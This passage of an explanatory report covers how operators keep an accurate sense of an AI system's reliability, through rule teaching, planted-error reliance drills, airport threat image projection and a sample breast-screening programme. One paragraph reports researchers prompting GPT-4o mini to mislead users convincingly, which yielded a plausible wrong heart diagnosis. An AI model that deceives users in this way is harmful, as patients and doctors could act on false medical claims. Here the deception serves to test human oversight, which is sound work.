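On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 38 percent of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had one, which covered 11 percent. An operator who applied that one rule perfectly would still have no rule for the other 89 percent. Two old models are weak evidence, but if better models' errors are generally more scattered, teaching rules will help less.

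The second problem was finding the patterns. Stringham and colleagues compared several methods by how well their descriptions matched the known patterns, on a scale from 1 to 5. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and ask what they had in common. It scored higher than the 2023 method in five of seven comparisons, including 4.5 against 2.4 on the mathematical exam subjects. The 2023 method never scored above 3.25. Its description for abstract algebra, for example, was "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which gives a user little idea which questions to watch out for.

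The third was the measure, which in the 2023 experiment was the number of questions people finally got right. People alone got only 53 percent of the exam questions right, so, like operators who have lost the underlying skill, many could correctly doubt the AI's answer without having a better one.

### Better predictions in some subjects, worse in others

Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only to predict when the model would fail. Twenty participants saw 20 exam questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned rules about its strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback and went through the same 20 questions again. The rules were the ones from 2023 and still had the same faults.

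Eighteen of the 20 participants did better the second time, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people. But no group repeated the questions without the lessons, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting people online, but trusted the answers of only two out of six.

Part of the improvement may come from how the test worked. Some questions, apparently five of the 20, matched none of the rules, and participants were supposed to recognise this. Their score on those questions rose from 0 to 63 percent, but before the lessons they didn't know the rules, so they had no way to tell that none applied. If these questions counted towards the overall score, they would have raised it by about 16 percentage points. Participants with graduate training in computer science improved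 by 11 points overall and the others by 20, so these questions could account for much of the gain.

The results by subject are more informative:

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
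| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The rules mentioned all but one of the subjects in which predictions improved and none of those in which predictions got worse, but participants seem to have applied the rules to the latter anyway. According to one rule, the model did well on questions related to sociology. Participants probably applied this to questions about moral scenarios, since the number of times they expected the model to fail on these fell from 16 to three. According to another, the model did badly on mathematical questions with calculations. Participants apparently extended this to statistics and machine learning, where they then underestimated the model.

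The participants had learned the rules but misjudged which questions each one covered. A misunderstood rule can be worse than none, since before the lessons they had been right about moral scenarios nearly two times out of three. The contrasting examples from 2021 address this problem. If participants had seen a sociology question that the model got right next to a moral scenario that it got wrong, they would have had a better idea of which questions the rule covered. Training can combine rules and examples, and a rule about old laboratory results or handwritten forms may need only one or two examples because operators can recognise these cases at a glance.

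## Practice and testing on the job

Operators forget some of what they learn in training, and the AI system's next update may make the rest wrong. An organisation can keep their sense of its reliability current by planting errors for them to catch, asking for their judgement before showing them the AI's, reviewing real failures with them, and having them work without the system from time to time. Planted errors have the most data behind them, but nearly all of it comes from people searching X-ray images for weapons or tumours rather than people checking an AI system.

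### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that employers secretly put mistakes into an AI system's output to see whether staff notice. They compare these reliance drills to the fake scam emails companies send to test employees. Operators work as usual and report any output that looks wrong, without knowing when a drill will come.

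In the main example, doctors use an AI assistant to draft emails to patients. As a drill, the assistant adds a small but important medical mistake to about one email in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send that email, the email system blocks it and the doctor learns of the mistake at once. Doctors can suspend drills when an email is urgent.

Hunter and colleagues would first warn people who miss mistakes, then send those who keep missing them on a course. If many people miss them, the employer should change how the work is done or, in an extreme case, withdraw the AI. They would also talk to staff after each drill, partly so that nobody starts to distrust everything the AI produces or switches to an unmonitored chatbot. They rule out live drills for nuclear command, and would use only a training environment to test military operators who watch for attacks.

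An investigator can write the mistakes or have the model produce them. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, then asked it which heart condition causes a widely split second heart sound. It answered aortic stenosis and gave a plausible explanation. Without the instruction, it usually gave the right answer, atrial septal defect.

Employers should score the hit rate together with the false-alarm rate, over many more than ten planted mistakes. At 40 emails a day, one planted mistake per thousand comes to about ten a year. A doctor who catches 90 percent of mistakes would still miss at least one of the ten about 65 percent of the time, and Hunter and colleagues would then flag her as potentially over-reliant. A doctor who rejected every draft would pass. A missed mistake also doesn't prove over-reliance by their definition, which is following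 the AI on a problem one would have solved better alone, because the doctor might have made the same mistake unaided.

They suggest a trial with about 150 medical students to find out whether drills reduce over-reliance, but report no results.

### Planted weapons at airports

Airports have used a similar method for more than 20 years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. Screeners have no AI recommendation to accept or override, so the method is a precedent for planting test cases but not for testing reliance on AI.

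Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure was statistical reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has a reliability of *r*, a test *k* times as long should have a reliability of

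*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. By the formula, doubling the number to 200 raises reliability to 0.82, just above the minimum of 0.8 that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for an individual. The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months, so most had enough at first. But as the average score rose towards 90 percent, screeners' scores became more alike, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.8 rose from 159 to 324. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10 percent of them a year.

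Screeners who scored higher on planted images also did better in covert tests. In about 1,200 of these tests, people working for the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items past the screeners, who found 79 percent of the items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, or roughly an 85 percent chance instead of 79. Buser and colleagues warn against reading the score as the share of real threats a screener would catch, because screeners did better on planted images than in the covert tests. An earlier study they cite found a link between scores and covert test results in one data set but not in another.

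All the screeners saw planted images, so the data can't show whether the images made them better at their job. The system also recorded no usable false-alarm rate, which means a screener could have raised her score simply by stopping more bags.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

Airports plant threats partly because people are bad at finding things they seldom see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed this in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3 percent to only about 1 percent. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where half the images showed cancer.

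| | In ordinary work | In the session |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers missed** | 30% | 12% |
| **Healthy images reported as abnormal** | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six radiologists in the session. The rates correspond to a d' of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the session, and the response bias changed from slightly reluctant to report a cancer to slightly eager. So when cancers were common, the radiologists became more willing to report one and perhaps also better at recognising one, though the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The radiologists knew that the session was an experiment, which may have made them look harder, but Evans and colleagues argue that people would, if anything, try harder when the patients seem real.

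People tend to get worse at spotting items as those items become rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of searches in a smartphone game about baggage screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. If the same holds for people who check AI systems, they will be worst at catching errors in the most accurate systems, because those errors are the rarest.

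Another way to make errors less rare is to show people many of them in a short burst. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher, and only bursts with feedback helped. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the experiment. People searched 1,000 bags, 2 percent of which contained a target, and at intervals they also searched blocks of 40 bags, half of which contained one. They missed no more targets in the 2 percent blocks than in the bursts, but their false alarms also rose, so d' stayed about the same. In two later experiments, with newly trained airport screeners and with specialists who examine cervical cells, bursts also raised d'. The screeners' improvement lasted when threats became rare again,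 according to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Chen and Howe note that such effects wear off within a few dozen images, so people would need several bursts a day.

Chen and Howe tested whether planting targets is a better use of time than a second reader. In their experiments, people looked for faint letters or blurred discs on a noisy background. Either two people searched every image, or one person searched each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent and made people more willing to report one, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence of a higher d'. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. The searchers were not radiologists, and only 14 took part in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest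 benefit.

Planting errors therefore reliably changes how much doubt people need before they act, but only sometimes helps them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. As with general warnings, the first effect alone is useful only where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Operators can also write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI's answer then can't influence theirs, and the record shows when the AI changed somebody's mind and whether it should have. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this method in 2021, along with delaying the AI's answer and showing it only on request. People accepted wrong advice less often with these methods than when the AI simply explained its answer. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an employer who introduces such a method can expect complaints.

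Committing to an answer may also make people stubborn. In Berger and colleagues' data, people seldom switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one. Nobody knows how much of that reluctance came from having already answered, but reducing commission errors would not be worth making people ignore good advice.

The main drawback is the extra time. If checking an output takes one minute and working out an answer first adds three, doing so for every case makes the work take four times as long. Doing it for one case in 20, chosen at random, adds 15 percent.

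On the same cases, operators can estimate the chance that the AI's output is right before they learn the outcome. This takes a few seconds and resembles the task in which Li and Steyvers's participants improved so quickly. A simple score for each estimate is

(*p* − *g*)²,

where *p* is the stated chance and *g* is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Take again the system that is right on 99.9 percent of routine cases and half of the unusual ones. The man who says "95 percent" every time averages about 0.048, while the colleague who says "99.9" for routine cases and "50" for unusual ones averages about 0.026. Unlike calibration error, this score improves when an operator learns to tell the cases apart. Of course, it works only where somebody eventually finds out the truth, including for outputs that nobody questioned.

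### Reviewing failures together

Each operator sees few errors, but operators can share reports of them. The operator in the earlier example met about five errors a year, which would probably not include all five kinds. Ten colleagues who report every error to each other would learn of about 50 a year, almost certainly including all five kinds.

Breast screening offers a model for practice on the job. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that both European guidelines and the manual of Norway's screening programme recommend regular reviews of earlier mammograms. In some studies, up to half of the cancers showed visible signs on an earlier mammogram, ranging from a harmless-looking spot to an obvious tumour.

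Hindsight makes such reviews misleading. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers radiologists missed range from 10 to 35 percent, depending partly on whether the reviewers knew about the later cancer. Someone who knows where the tumour appeared will easily see it on the old image, and may conclude that any careful colleague would have overruled the AI. A better review would mix the AI's failures with similar cases it got right, and have participants judge them all before learning which are which. This takes more preparation, but it shows whether the AI's errors had any sign that operators could have noticed.

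### Working without the system

Operators also need to keep the skill they use to check the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that they regularly do the work unaided, partly so that someone in the organisation still understands it well enough to oversee it.

Aviation has the most experience with unaided practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual flying errors and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, but it set no quota of hours. The following year, Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without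 a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but the result suggests that unaided practice should exercise judgement as well as technique. A radiologist, for example, would gain little from measuring tumours by hand if the AI had already found them.

Working unaided lowers accuracy if the AI is any good. Suppose an operator is right 97 percent of the time with the system and 92 percent without it. Spending one working day in 20 without it would add 2.5 errors per 1,000 cases overall. An organisation can avoid most of this harm by running the AI afterwards and having somebody recheck the cases where the operator and the AI disagree. The operator still gets the practice, and the disagreements are useful in the next review.

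### An illustration for a breast screening department

The following programme, an invented and untested example, combines these methods. Ten radiologists each read 10,000 mammograms a year with an AI program that flags suspicious images. Two radiologists read each woman's images, so the department screens 50,000 women a year. About 400 of them have cancer, and the AI misses one in eight, or 50.

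The department plants 100 old cases a year among each radiologist's work, about two a week:

| Planted case | Number per year | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI missed | 40 | call the patient back |
| Healthy image that the AI flagged | 20 | clear |
| Cancer that the AI flagged | 20 | call the patient back |
| Healthy image that the AI cleared | 20 | clear |

The last two rows are included because without them, anyone who recognised a planted case would know that the AI was wrong. All the planted cases come from former patients whose outcomes are known. They carry invented names, and the software keeps them out of the medical records. Nobody alters the AI's output for a current patient, so a failure in the drill software can't hide a real cancer. In the study by Evans and colleagues, only radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report learned that the case was planted.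 Here the radiologist learns this after every planted case, whatever she decided, and immediately sees the correct answer.

The missed cancers should be ones that this version of the AI actually missed, and should include different kinds of failure. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* found two kinds when it tested a program on women who had had breast surgery or had marker clips in the breast. In 18 cases, a cancer came to light after a screening that had found nothing. The program gave eight of these images a low score and marked the wrong part of the breast in seven others. A radiologist needs to search the whole image to catch the first kind of failure, and to look beyond the AI's mark to catch the second.

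For every planted case, the software records the radiologist's decision, the location of anything she marked and the time she took. On one real case in 20, she gives her own reading first and then estimates the chance that the AI is right. The department could add eye tracking. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it in a drone-monitoring task to assess whether people verified AI messages. But eye tracking is intrusive, and the students in the life-support simulator showed that people can look at a reading without taking it in. Once a month, each radiologist reads for half a day without the AI, and once a quarter they all review its latest failures.

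A radiologist who catches 22 or fewer of the 40 missed cancers in a year gets a follow-up test. A radiologist who catches 70 percent of such cancers on average, the rate Evans and colleagues found in ordinary work, would score that low by chance about 3 percent of the time. One who catches only half would do so about 79 percent of the time. In a group of ten radiologists who all average 70 percent, there is a 28 percent chance each year that at least one will score 22 or lower, so a low score shouldn't lead directly to retraining. A trigger based on a shorter run of cases, such as three misses in a row, would be worse, because a radiologist who averages 70 percent has about an even chance of missing three in a row at some point in the year.

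The follow-up is a set of difficult images read away from the clinic, as in PERFORMS, a self-assessment scheme for breast screening. *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* (Chen, Dong and Gale, 2014) reports that about 700 people took each round of 120 cases and found between 82 and 93 percent of the cancers on average. A radiologist who misses cancers in daily work and also does badly on this test needs retraining in reading mammograms. If she does well on the test, she can recognise the cancers, so shorter sessions or a burst of planted cases at the start of the day would probably help her more.

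Some problems are shared by the whole group. Together, the radiologists see about 100 planted AI misses a quarter. If they catch most of these misses but only half of the ones in women with surgical clips, all of them need a session on such images. After an AI update, the department runs the new version on all the old cases, drops the ones it now gets right and resets the scores.

Reading the planted cases takes about 1 percent of the radiologists' time. Preparing them takes more, and Evans and colleagues found it challenging. The benefit is easy to overestimate. Each radiologist reads images of about 80 real cancers a year, and the AI misses ten of them. If the programme raised her hit rate on those ten from 70 to 80 percent, she would find one more cancer a year, which the second reader would sometimes have found anyway.

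### What planted errors can do to operators

Planted cases make an AI system look worse than it is. In the example, a radiologist sees 80 real cancers, of which the AI misses ten, and 60 planted ones, of which it missed 40. She therefore sees the AI miss 36 percent of cancers, although its real miss rate is 12.5 percent. The software tells her which cases were planted, so she could subtract them, but people don't adjust their expectations reliably enough to depend on that. The department should regularly publish the AI's real miss rate. It should also track the share of healthy women the radiologists call back, because an increase of one percentage point would mean about 100 more callbacks a year per radiologist.

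Operators may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot these signs gets a good score without getting better at finding real threats. None of the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues reported recognising a planted case, but each saw only about seven or eight in nine months.

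Real past errors are more convincing than invented ones. A language model told to mislead its user may make different kinds of mistakes from the ones it makes by accident. But even practice with real errors can't prepare operators for a failure that the next version introduces. In the training experiments with the life-support simulator, practice with missed alarms didn't help students catch wrong diagnoses, which is a reason to expect little protection against unfamiliar kinds of error.

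Tests can create a new kind of mistake. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume that a bag is safe once the screen shows that nothing was planted in it. They should be most worried then, because whatever made them suspicious is really in the bag. Covert tests with real objects help prevent this mistake.

Finally, the records can be used against staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting errors and responding to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. But it calls such monitoring a form of workplace surveillance and warns that a measure loses its value once people start working towards it. If radiologists' pay depended on how many planted errors they caught, they would have reason to warn each other about the planted cases.

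### Rules instead of intuition

With so much effort needed to maintain a skill that is often weak, some organisations may prefer to do without it. They could measure where a system fails and have software decide which cases go to a person. For each kind of case, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the person's error rate, *L* the loss from an error and *C* the cost of the person's time. The person should take over when

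(*e* − *h*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 percent of unusual cases and a person on 10 percent, while on routine cases the AI is wrong on 0.1 percent and the person on 1 percent. An unusual case should go to the person if an error costs more than 2.5 times as much as the person's time on the case. Routine cases should stay with the AI even if the person's time is free, because the person would make ten times as many errors. A rule like this serves the same purpose as an operator's sense of reliability, but it isn't affected by fatigue, forgetting or the drop in attention that can follow a good month.

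There is good evidence on this side. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, language models' internal probabilities separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones considerably better than people did. Human vetoes can also do harm. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI program acted as the first reader and a person as the second. The second readers missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly flagged and they had dismissed. The AI had also missed the other 32, so full automation would not have found them. To decide whether the veto is worth keeping, a hospital would also have to count the cancers only the person found and the false alarms the person correctly dismissed.

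Routing rules still leave people with many cases to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make 76 percent of results reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. Nobody could have predicted that difference, 96 reviews per 1,000 cases, from the accuracy figures. With either system, reviewers still had to recognise what was wrong.

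The best reply to the case for rules is that somebody has to notice when a rule stops working. After the software upgrades on the Scottish X-ray machines, a rule that sent high-scoring mammograms to a radiologist would have sent three times as many, although the women had not changed. If scores had dropped instead, the rule could have missed cancers without anyone noticing. Rules also use only what the computer records. A doctor who knows that her patient has stopped taking her tablets can doubt a recommendation that every such rule would accept. The error rates in the formula come from cases with known answers, and in many fields those answers come from people who can still do the work. If nobody reads the routine cases any more, *e* gradually goes out of date.

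So rules should take over where cases are plentiful, outcomes are known and conditions are stable, as long as people keep checking a random sample of what the rules let through. This may also help the people who review the remaining cases, because people miss fewer errors when they expect to find some. In the example, errors make up about 5 percent of all cases but half of the unusual ones. The operator's own judgement matters most for cases that fit no measured category and for systems that change faster than anyone can measure them. Where an error does little harm and is easy to undo, full automation is often sensible, and operators don't need drills to supervise it.
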